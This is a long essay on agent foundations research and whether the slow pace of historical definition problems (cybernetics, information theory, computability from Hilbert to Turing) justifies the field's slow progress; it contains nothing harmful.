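# How long foundational problems in mathematics take, and what that says about agent foundations

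## Agent foundations and the argument from slow mathematics

Agent foundations is a research field that seeks exact mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, which are systems that have beliefs and goals and act on them. It focuses especially on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so are smaller than that world and can be copied, altered or predicted. Most people in the field joined because they worried about artificial intelligence. They doubt that anyone can give a very capable AI system safe goals without first understanding what it means for a system to have a goal, or to reason well with limited resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did most of the early work.

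After more than ten years, agent foundations still lacks its central results. Researchers who disagree about whether that is a bad sign often cite the history of mathematics, where some famous problems stayed open for decades or centuries. They mostly agree on the facts of that history, but some take comfort from it and others despair.

### A question from the field

How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet had time to prove? For example, no known method would let a computer calculate the digit of π in the 10^100th decimal place, but a sensible person asked to bet on whether it is a 7 would put the chance at one in ten.

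The ordinary rules of probability rule out the answer of one in ten. Suppose the digit is 7. Then a calculation, however long, proves the statement "the digit is 7" from a finite number of axioms of arithmetic. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that logically implies it. The reasoner gives the axioms probability 1, so it must also give "the digit is 7" probability 1. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning forces the probability to 0.

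The rules describe someone who has already finished every possible calculation. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or machine has it. A replacement would need rules that a reasoner with limited time can follow, and it is hard to decide what those rules should require. Requiring the reasoner's estimate for a statement to approach 1 if it later finds a proof seems reasonable but is not enough, because a reasoner could meet that requirement by giving every undecided statement a probability of one half until it finds a proof or a refutation. It would then give one half to each of the ten possible values of the digit, and these probabilities would add up to 5 instead of 1, even though exactly one value is correct. So the definition must also require that estimates for related statements fit together before any proof arrives, and that the reasoner learn regularities such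 as the one-in-ten frequency of digits. Each added requirement raises the question of whether any reasoner can meet them all at once. In 2016, MIRI researchers proposed an exact criterion called logical induction.

The essay *Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", explains that the phenomenon the field studies does not depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers do not need to handle physical things. They are also not yet sure which mathematical objects they should study, which in the essay's view makes this a harder type of research. Outsiders sometimes ask what experiments the researchers plan, and conclude from the answer that the work is detached from reality. The field has few experiments and no agreed list of theorems to prove, so outsiders have very little to measure it by, which is one reason people compare it to other slow problems.

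### From MIRI's agenda to 2026

MIRI set out the programme in 2014 in a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. The problems it listed included reasoning about unproved mathematics, decision theory, and how an agent could trust a more capable successor. Researchers first focused on reflection, meaning agents that reason about themselves. From about 2017 the focus moved to the wider puzzle of agents embedded in their world, and later towards abstraction, meaning how an agent can describe a complicated world in a few useful terms. The staff changed almost completely from one period to the next.

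By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and once the best-known advocate of agent foundations research, was saying that too little time remained for it to have much effect. At the start of 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations team left that year. In 2025 and 2026 the work has continued in small groups, such as the non-profit Dovetail and the circle around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, and among independent researchers funded by grants. MIRI averaged roughly four publicly visible researchers on these questions in the decade to 2021, and the whole field today has perhaps a few dozen.

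### One event, many reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to predict how it will go. An insurer pricing a policy for a sixty-year-old looks up how many sixty-year-olds died last year. But this customer also smokes and runs marathons, and sixty-year-old smokers die at a different rate from sixty-year-old runners. The English logician John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that a single event has any number of properties and therefore belongs to any number of classes. Each class has its own frequency, and the event itself doesn't determine which class is right. Insurers can manage this problem because they have data on millions of deaths, which lets them use narrow classes, but anyone forecasting how long a foundational problem will take has far fewer cases.

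Agent foundations also belongs to many reference classes. It tries to make an informal notion exact, which puts it in a class with some of the great episodes in logic. It is also a young field with very little money, and young fields often look unimpressive in their first decade whether or not they later flourish. But philosophers have written about agency and rational belief for far longer than a decade, so one could equally start the count with them and call the problem very old. Agent foundations is also the project of a small circle that mostly worked outside universities, and few people would base their hopes on the record of such groups. Anyone who says that agent foundations is on schedule or behind has already chosen one of these classes for comparison.

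### A hundred years of work

An exchange in early 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much agent foundations work first appears, shows how far informed people can differ over the same decade. It began with a magazine essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which attacked the campaign to slow down AI development. Landau-Taylor wrote that the campaign's supporters cannot explain why going slower would lead to wiser decisions, except for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, posted the essay's opening on the forum and invited readers to engage with it.

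One reader objected that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research, which, unlike institution-building, accumulates over both short and long periods. Pace replied that he had become pessimistic about solving the open technical problems even with a hundred years of work. He thought success was possible but not probable.

When someone asked why, he gave two reasons. He had looked at the best agent foundations work of about ten years, and although he saw progress in it, including logical induction, he did not feel that it was on track to be "a clear ~10% of the work needed". He had also watched the number of people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, grow about a hundredfold, and he thought most of the newcomers had avoided the real problem and worked on easier ones.

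The figure of a tenth matters because a field that does a tenth of its work in ten years will finish in a hundred at the same pace. Doing less than that in a decade suggests that a century won't be enough. This assumes steady progress, and Pace said he was not confident that it made sense to count linearly. He gave "maybe a 25% chance of success" in a hundred years, which he described as a gut figure, for a favourable case in which he builds the field slowly and sets much of its culture. He would be less confident if there were as many disruptions as there had recently been in the real world.

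A second commenter, in the thread under *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, was fairly pleased with the same ten years. He imagined AI and intelligence enhancement frozen at their present level for a century, and listed half a dozen advances that he thought might be early steps towards a science of intelligence. For a normal scientific field with no deadline, he wrote, "I would feel very good about our progress here", particularly given how small the field was. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs about €1.2 billion a year, and he guessed that twenty years of spending on technical AI safety and governance came to less than that. With a hundred years to prepare, he expected to feel mostly good even if people then had to get the alignment of a superhuman system right on the first attempt. The actual situation looked bad to him because of "the sheer lack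 of time".

Pace and the optimist disagree partly because they counted different work. Pace named work in agent foundations and close to it. The optimist also included research on the algorithms that neural networks learn, which has by far the most papers of any entry on his list, and some theory linking AI systems to human brains. He conceded that much of the core work behind another entry was more than ten years old and that alignment researchers had not known about it. Judging agent foundations alone would mean removing a good part of his list. But if a theory of agents eventually comes out of the study of trained networks, then Pace counted too narrowly, and nobody can settle that until such a theory exists.

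Participants in the thread then discussed whether enough exceptionally gifted people had ever worked on the problem. One said that humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt.

### The argument in premises

Nobody in the thread set out the argument from slow mathematics step by step, and its defenders usually leave it at a sentence. In full it runs:

1. Agent foundations is like the deep problems of mathematics and logic.
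2. Those problems took decades or more, although very able people worked on them.
3. So a decade without a solution shows neither that agent foundations is a dead end nor that its researchers lack talent.

A small calculation shows how much the inference can bear. Suppose that problems of this kind, when they have a solution at all, have a one-in-ten chance of yielding it within ten years. Someone starts out at even odds between "soluble" and "dead end", and ten years go by without a solution. That outcome had a probability of 0.9 if the problem is soluble and 1 if it is a dead end, so by Bayes' rule the probability of "soluble" becomes

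0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47,

hardly lower than the 0.5 it started from. Now suppose instead that such problems usually fall fast, with a nine-in-ten chance in the first decade. The same empty decade takes the probability down to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. The step to the conclusion is good, then, provided that the cases really are slow and really are alike. (The same sum works for "able researchers" against "researchers without the talent for it", since on a slow problem both groups would most likely have nothing final to show after ten years.)

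People in the field have applied this reasoning to their own work. In 2021 a researcher outside MIRI gave better than even odds that his alignment plan, which began with clearing up basic confusions about agency, would work in time. A MIRI researcher replied that the institute had been pursuing nearly the same goal, and that every two years it had gone without progress should count as at least one year of failure for the plan. The MIRI researcher added that this shouldn't change the odds very much, because so few people had been working on the problem.

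Pace, however, based his pessimism on the size and quality of the partial results, not on the lack of a solution. To answer him with the history of mathematics, a defender of agent foundations has to show that problems people later solved had similarly thin partial results after ten years, not just that they took a long time to solve.

The argument also cannot rule out that agent foundations is a dead end. The participant who thought humanity had hardly tried allowed that the problem might be unsolvable, and he gave an example from mathematics. Between 1910 and 1913 Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from a fixed system of logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of that sort can settle every question of arithmetic. The participant wrote that if the whole world had worked on Russell and Whitehead's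 goal, people might have reached Gödel's theorem sooner, but would probably just have wasted more time. An observer in 1920 would have seen able people and an unfinished task, much like an observer of a slow but solvable problem. Deep mathematics includes both kinds of problem, so anyone who compares agent foundations to it has to accept that agent foundations could be either kind.

A pessimist can grant everything in the first two premises and still reach a gloomy conclusion. All he needs to add is a deadline:

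1. Agent foundations is like the deep problems of mathematics and logic.
2. Those problems took decades or more, although very able people worked on them.
3. AI systems that outmatch human beings will arrive sooner than that.
4. So the theory will come too late, unless people gain more time or abler people take up the work.

The pleased commenter holds nearly this view, since he thought the progress was good but the time too short. Pace's remedy was to raise human intelligence, which became drastically more important to him as his hopes for a hundred years of ordinary research fell. He guessed that he would be slightly more excited to try this route even if a century were available. Neither of them appealed to the history of mathematics, but a one-in-four chance over a century, from someone who also sees real progress, already places the problem among the very slow ones. One reader feared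 that smarter people would speed up AI development more than alignment, unless only those working on alignment received the enhancement.

The premise that divides the two camps, the deadline, is open to dispute. According to Landau-Taylor, those who fear superhuman AI expect it perhaps within three to five years and probably within a few decades. He rated the premises of their wider case from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". Defenders of agent foundations add that policy might delay superhuman AI, and that close human oversight of the first very capable systems might hold for a decade or two, which would leave time for theory before stronger systems arrived.

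How much the history of mathematics matters depends on which of these dates is right. If the field has five years, success is unlikely whether such problems typically take forty years or a hundred and fifty. If it has fifty years, that difference could determine whether the work is a reasonable bet.

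## Choosing problems that are like agent foundations

The argument from slow mathematics assumes that agent foundations is like the deep problems of mathematics and logic, but those problems differ greatly from one another. Fermat's Last Theorem is a particularly poor comparison, even though it is famous and took more than 350 years to prove, because everyone who worked on it knew from the start exactly what they had to show.

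### Proof problems and definition problems

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The claim still meant the same thing when Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. P versus NP, which Stephen Cook stated in 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Fermat's Last Theorem and P versus NP are proof problems, meaning that the question already has an exact statement and answering it takes only a proof or a counterexample.

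Probability and computability, by contrast, began as definition problems, in which the central notion lacks an exact definition and finding one is most of the work. Gamblers and insurers calculated odds for centuries before anyone defined probability exactly, and people followed mechanical procedures for even longer before Alan Turing and others defined, in 1936, what such procedures can do. A referee can't check a proposed definition of probability line by line, as they could a proof of Fermat's claim, because there is no earlier exact statement to check it against.

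Proof problems often depend on earlier solutions to definition problems. Nobody could have stated P versus NP before 1936, and researchers took about thirty more years to settle on what "quickly" should mean. The problem's official age doesn't include the time spent on that earlier work.

The central questions of agent foundations are definition problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey by outsiders to the field, describes agent foundations as an attempt to formalise concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation, which are "currently fairly fuzzy and undertheorized". In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any. He expects agency to come in degrees, since a thermostat pursues a temperature and a chess engine pursues checkmate.

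The field also has some proof problems, where its definitions are already exact. One of Levine's examples concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". The system can verify that if S has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so will cooperate itself. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves S.

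This version of FairBot may search through proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and Levine asks how long the search must be before two copies cooperate. That question is exact, so other open conjectures are a fair guide to how long it might take to answer, though a poor guide to how long it will take to define an agent.

### Explication and deconfusion

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of how to replace a vague notion with an exact one, most fully in a 1950 book on probability. He called the method explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A scientific concept is fruitful if many general laws or theorems use it. Simplicity matters least, and mainly helps to choose between candidates that do equally well on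 the other three requirements.

Making a concept more fruitful can make it less similar to the old one. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is heavy enough to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Carnap accepted such changes where they made the concept more fruitful. The old concept is inexact, so the new one has nothing exact to match. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* explains, this means that no explication is simply "correct", only more suitable than another for some purpose.

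Logical induction, the criterion that MIRI researchers proposed in 2016 for reasoning about unproved mathematics, shows how the requirements apply. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which the reasoner will buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, while a slow process produces proofs. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from those prices. The criterion is exact and stays close to the ordinary idea that nobody can make free money from sensible odds. Its fruitfulness is harder to judge because it depends on what people go on to prove or build with the criterion.

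Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems came from the vagueness of ordinary language and would disappear once people stated them precisely. That reply is less reassuring in agent foundations, because an elegant definition of "goal" could leave out whatever makes a capable AI system dangerous, and the system would be as dangerous as before. Carnap also allowed that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical version, and "goal" and "belief" are psychological concepts.

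MIRI calls this kind of work "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update* as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not give a good answer when asked why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. After Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts in the nineteenth century, an ordinary student could learn the answer. Soares also described how James Clerk Maxwell turned Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism into a few equations, and how Archimedes did useful work in calculus long before anyone had a general method to teach.

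These examples took very different lengths of time. Maxwell published his full equations in 1865, 34 years after Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, while roughly nineteen centuries separated Archimedes and Newton. A footnote adds more cases, including Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of analysis and the slow acceptance of complex numbers. All of these efforts succeeded. That is reasonable for Soares's purpose, which was to explain what deconfusion is, but a forecaster who relied on his list would conclude that deconfusion always works in the end.

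MIRI's aim is also looser than Carnap's, since people can become less confused without arriving at an exact concept. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several goals supporters might have for the research. Someone who wants only deconfusion may be content with an imprecise theory. Precise specification requires a theory exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI system that they understand. Prediction requires a theory that roughly forecasts the behaviour of any agent, including one trained by methods nobody understands.

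The right comparison depends on which of these the field needs. Computability is a good comparison if it needs a precise specification, since Turing's definition specified for engineers what a general-purpose machine had to be able to do. Critics in Rice and Manheim's survey doubt that any comparably precise theory of rational agents exists. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Abram Demski of MIRI said in 2018 that he did not believe in a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world", but that he was still confused and worked on agent foundations for that reason. If he is right, the field could succeed without producing anything like Turing's definition, and past cases of partial clarification would be better guides to its pace.

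### The analogy with computer science

Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, defended the comparison with computability in his August 2025 essay *Agent foundations*. He likened the field to computer science, in that neither field's subject depends on any particular material. He argued that once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check against reality.

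Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out computability theory by thought alone, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. But Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, and Altair thinks Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory without inventing the transistor, if they had believed that the world depended on it. He thinks agent foundations researchers are in the same position. They have spent decades among agents and need to understand facts they already have. He wrote that chemistry was different, because everyday observation could never have settled the true theory of matter.

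Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but this is doubtful. Two commenters recalled that Turing's theory came out of a question in pure logic and that his practical work on machines came later, and Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, Turing developed the theory without any use in mind. That makes its later usefulness look more like luck and less like the result of a plan that others can follow.

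In a reply to the essay, an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety argued that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to describe the world and never hear about the great majority that did not. Computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition. Saying that agency resembles computation therefore assumes that agency can also be defined neatly, which is the point in dispute.

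The same critic objected to the lack of experiments, arguing that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking models don't, and researchers need data to tell them apart. Researchers who cannot think of a relevant experiment therefore cannot find out that their theory is wrong, however carefully they prove its theorems. Altair had written that existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. The critic answered that humans and current AI models are both partly agents and can both be studied, and asked why, if a theory of agency applies to neither, anyone should expect it to apply to the first very powerful AI systems.

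Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that began in thought experiments or mathematics, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing machines, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. Most experiments also lead nowhere, aysja pointed out, so the number of failures is as much an argument against experiment as against theory. A few of the theoretical successes were also so valuable, in aysja's view, that they could justify a low success rate. The critic replied that those ideas became reliable knowledge only after experimenters had tested them and thrown out the mistaken versions.

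Altair replied that he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one yet, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. That is a fair reply to someone who asks for tests now. But it also means that the researchers can so far rely only on their own judgement to tell whether they are on the right path, and the longer this lasts, the more serious the critic's worry becomes.

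Mateusz Bagiński, a commenter who found much of the essay persuasive, suggested that agents might turn out to be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where theorists prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate a great deal. He mentioned Kleiber's law, according to which an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. Max Kleiber found it by measurement in the early 1930s. In 1997 Geoffrey West and two colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks, such as blood vessels, that carry resources through a body. If agency is like metabolism, someone will have to find its regularities empirically before theorists can explain them.

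The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to argue against reasoning about intelligence as if it were physics. Ngo later said in the thread that his position had changed dramatically, and that he now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Cybernetics, general systems theory and information theory

The critic spoke of forgotten theories only in general, and aysja's list contains only successes. Judging the comparison also requires programmes that resembled agent foundations when they began but achieved much less than their founders hoped. Cybernetics is the closest example. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that a system acts with a purpose when it keeps correcting itself according to its remaining distance from its target, as a homing torpedo does, or a hand reaching for a glass. This was a definition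 of having a goal, and mathematicians are still looking for a satisfactory one more than eighty years later.

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) promised a single theory of control and communication in animals and machines. Between 1946 and 1953 its supporters met at the Macy conferences, which brought together mathematicians, engineers, neurologists and anthropologists. Some supporters hoped to extend the theory to whole societies. Research under the name cybernetics continued at full strength into the 1970s, about thirty years in all. In the United States, funding then went elsewhere, and a few small societies and journals carried on.

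Many pieces of cybernetics survived. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's simplified model of a nerve cell is an ancestor of today's neural networks, and biologists and engineers still use the language of feedback. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby showed that a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In 1970 he and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, a theorem that agent foundations researchers still discuss. But nobody turned these results into the common foundation that Wiener had promised, and today the people who study control, computation and the brain work in separate disciplines.

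Cybernetics ran experiments and still failed, so the experiments the critic recommends don't guarantee success. Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units. Whenever a disturbance pushed its needles out of range, it rewired itself at random until they settled. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that steered towards light. Old ideas also come back. A commenter under *Agent foundations* offered, as his best definition so far, that agents keep their internal state within viable bounds despite disturbances, which the homeostat already did in 1948, and can also represent goals and act on them.

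General systems theory was broader still. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed it from the 1930s onwards and looked for principles that hold for every system, whatever its parts and the forces between them. He had noticed that the same equations turn up in unrelated fields. One growth curve, for example, can describe both a colony of bacteria and a human population. He and several others founded a society for the subject in the mid-1950s, and his main book appeared in 1968. One of the society's founders, the economist Kenneth Boulding, warned in 1956 that a theory of practically everything could end up with almost no content. He was largely right, since the theory produced few theorems that specialists needed. But its idea of an open system, which keeps its form while matter and energy flow through it, passed into biology, management and family therapy, and the society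 still meets under another name.

In 1948, the year of Wiener's book, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and solved a definition problem almost completely. Shannon measured information by how uncertain the receiver is before a symbol arrives. If a source produces the possible symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each symbol carries on average

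H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

bits of information. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47, since the receiver could mostly have guessed the result. Shannon listed three properties that such a measure should have and proved that no other formula has them all, apart from a change of unit. He also proved that nobody can compress messages below H bits per symbol on average without losing information, and that every noisy channel has a maximum rate below which people can make errors as rare as they like.

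Shannon's colleague Ralph Hartley had proposed a simpler measure in 1928, for messages that are all equally likely, so the definition took about twenty years from that first attempt. Shannon had been thinking about the problem since about 1939. He made it easier by leaving out meaning, which he called irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a sentence and a string of gibberish can carry the same number of bits. This suited telephone engineers, who needed to know how much a line could carry, although Strawson would have called it changing the subject, and anyone who wanted a theory of meaning could have complained. The founders of general systems theory had no comparable purpose to help them decide what to leave out.

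The distinction between cybernetics and information theory is partly a matter of labelling. Shannon spoke at the Macy conferences, Wiener worked on the same measure of information, and many cyberneticians counted information theory as part of their field. A historian who treats the two as one programme will judge it a partial success, while one who separates them will judge information theory a triumph and cybernetics a disappointment. Historians could divide agent foundations in the same way if somebody turns one of its questions into a thriving subject but nobody produces a theory of agents.

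Cybernetics attracted John von Neumann as well as Wiener and Shannon, so it is hard to believe that it had too few people, as a defender of the disappointing programmes might argue. More people might also have mostly wasted their time, as the participant in the 2025 exchange said of Russell and Whitehead's programme. That programme's aim was at least exact enough for Gödel to prove that nobody could achieve it. There was no such proof against cybernetics, so its supporters could always hope that the theory was a few years away.

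### A rule that admits failures

Leaving out such programmes distorts a forecast badly. Suppose there are ten attempts to make a vague notion exact. Four succeed, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and the other six never do. A historian who has heard only of the four will report that such problems take 25 years on average, and will advise a field with no final result after ten years to be patient. But nine of the ten attempts are unfinished after ten years, and only three of those nine will ever succeed. The field's chance of success is therefore one in three, although the historian's list made success look certain. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule started at even odds between "soluble" and "dead end", and we can't check those starting odds with a list of successes.

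The remedy is to choose cases by what people could see when the work began. A past programme belongs in the class if its founders set out to make an informal notion exact and expected other people to build on the result, whatever happened afterwards. Agent foundations met both conditions in 2014. Cybernetics, general systems theory and information theory all met them by 1950, and an observer that year would have had trouble predicting which would succeed. Computability and probability also qualify, as does Russell and Whitehead's programme, which ended in a proof that its aim was unachievable. Fermat's Last Theorem and P versus NP do not qualify, though we can still learn something from them about the size of research teams and how to judge unfinished work.

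Even with this rule, the list will overrepresent successful research programmes, because the least successful are the hardest to find. Few people now remember that the eminent psychologist Kurt Lewin tried to describe a person's situation and goals using topology in *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936). Histories of science mostly leave such books out. Old journals and conference programmes are better places to look, since their editors chose what to print before anyone knew what would last.

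## Deciding what counts as solved: the definition of computability

After choosing past cases, a forecaster has to record which of them succeeded and when. For a definition problem, someone has to judge whether a proposed definition is the right one, and able people may disagree. Computability is a useful example. Nearly everyone now counts the problem of defining it as solved, but Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, rejected one proposed definition and accepted another that turned out to be mathematically equivalent.

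To define computability, mathematicians had to define calculation by a fixed procedure, such as long division, which anybody can carry out by following instructions. They had used such procedures for over two thousand years without a general definition. Euclid described one for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers, and his readers could see that it worked. A definition becomes necessary only when someone wants to prove that a task has *no* procedure, because the proof must then cover every possible procedure.

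### Hilbert's problems and Gödel's theorems

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 problems for the new century. The tenth asked for a procedure that decides, in a finite number of steps, whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Anyone can look for solutions by trial and error, but if there are none, the search may never end. Hilbert didn't suggest that such a procedure might not exist, so he had no reason to define what a procedure is.

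In the 1920s Hilbert developed a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics. He wanted to write mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving strings of symbols from other strings, and then to prove by elementary reasoning about those strings that the rules could never produce a contradiction. In a 1928 textbook, he and Wilhelm Ackermann also stated the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. It asks for a procedure that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") is valid, which Gödel soon showed to be the same as provable. The claim that certain axioms imply a theorem can often be written as such a formula, so the procedure could in principle have settled a great many mathematical questions mechanically. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes Hilbert's tenth problem as a precursor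 of this more general question. In 1927 John von Neumann doubted that the procedure existed but had no idea how to prove that it didn't, as Soare (2008) relates in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*.

In 1931 Gödel upset the first part of the programme with his theorems. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". A consistent system cannot prove that sentence, so the sentence is true and the system is incomplete. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, let alone by the elementary means Hilbert had in mind.

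The decision problem remained open after these results. If every formula were either provable or refutable, a person could settle any formula by listing all possible proofs until one proved the formula or its negation. Gödel had shown that in arithmetic this search may never end. Some other procedure might still have determined which formulas have proofs, and nobody could rule that out without defining what a procedure is.

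### Two definitions from Princeton

The first exact definition of computability came out of Alonzo Church's work at Princeton in the early 1930s on a new logical foundation for mathematics, which included a notation for functions. Kleene (1981) explains in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that the expression "x⁴ + 3x² + 2" can refer either to a number, if x has a value, or to the function as a whole. Church wrote λx[x⁴ + 3x² + 2] for the function. To apply it to 2, one substitutes 2 for x and gets 30.

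Church's notation, the lambda calculus, also has no built-in numbers or arithmetic, so he represented each positive whole number as the instruction to apply a function that many times. The number 2 became λfx.f(f(x)), which means "apply f to x, then apply f to the result". A function on these numbers is lambda-definable if some expression, applied to the expression for any number, reduces by substitution to the expression for the function's value at that number.

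In his 1931 lectures, Church could define addition and the step from each number to the next. Stephen Kleene, a student in the course, developed the theory of whole numbers in Church's system for his doctorate, and by 1934 he had defined all the usual functions of arithmetic. Kleene recalled that before this research "no one guessed the richness of this subsystem". Meanwhile, Kleene and Barkley Rosser showed that Church's logic was inconsistent and could therefore prove anything, so the larger project failed. Judged by its original aim, Church's work would have looked like a failure in 1935, although it already contained a solution to a different problem.

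Mathematicians usually called something "effectively calculable" if a fixed procedure could calculate it. In 1934 Church proposed to Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, that the phrase should mean lambda-definable. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

Gödel developed his own candidate from a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive in this sense if we can derive exactly one value for every input from a finite set of equations by only substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. The equations m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1, for example, yield every sum. In 1931 Gödel had used a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, which build up each value from the previous one by a fixed scheme. Ackermann had published a function in 1928 that anyone can calculate in principle but that grows too fast to belong to that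 class. Gödel therefore had reason to be careful, and he was not sure that his wider class included every possible kind of recursion.

Church claimed more for Gödel's definition of recursive functions than Gödel did. In April 1935 he announced that the effectively calculable functions were the recursive ones. *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) begins by showing why calculability matters, using a function of the exponent n that equals 2 when Fermat's equation has a solution and 1 when it has none. Such a function exists, since one of the two values is correct for each n, but the difficulty is to find one that people can calculate. The paper then proves that no recursive function determines, for every pair of lambda expressions, whether one converts into the other. A two-page sequel, *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936), extended the result to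 first-order logic, which meant that Hilbert's decision problem had no solution if Church's definition was right.

### Turing machines and the halting argument

Alan Turing heard about the decision problem in 1935, in lectures by the topologist Max Newman at Cambridge. In April 1936, aged 23, he showed Newman a solution he had reached without knowing of Church's.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine with a tape that has as many squares as it needs. Each square is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states. The present state and the scanned symbol together fix its next action, which is to print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and go into a new state. His first example needs only four states and starts on a blank tape:

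| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

One of Turing's machines prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each digit. Turing showed how to write any machine's table of instructions as a single number, which for this machine has 47 digits. He then described a universal machine that, given a description of any other machine on its tape, prints what that machine would print. Programmers rely on the same idea whenever they store a program as data.

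Since machines can operate on descriptions of machines, we can ask whether a program could determine whether other programs ever stop. Suppose such a program, H, exists. Given any program P and any input, H always finishes and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever". We can then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P does with its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

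When D runs on its own text, it stops only if H printed "runs forever", and it runs forever only if H printed "stops". H's answer is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a program like H. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as input, D behaves differently from each program where that program's row meets the column for its own text, and these places form the diagonal.

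This version of the argument became standard later. Turing asked instead whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. He imagined a machine that would identify all the machines that do, and copy the first digit of the first one's sequence, the second digit of the second one's, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own description. To write its next digit, it must first calculate that same digit, so it gets stuck. Turing had a more direct proof, but he feared it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

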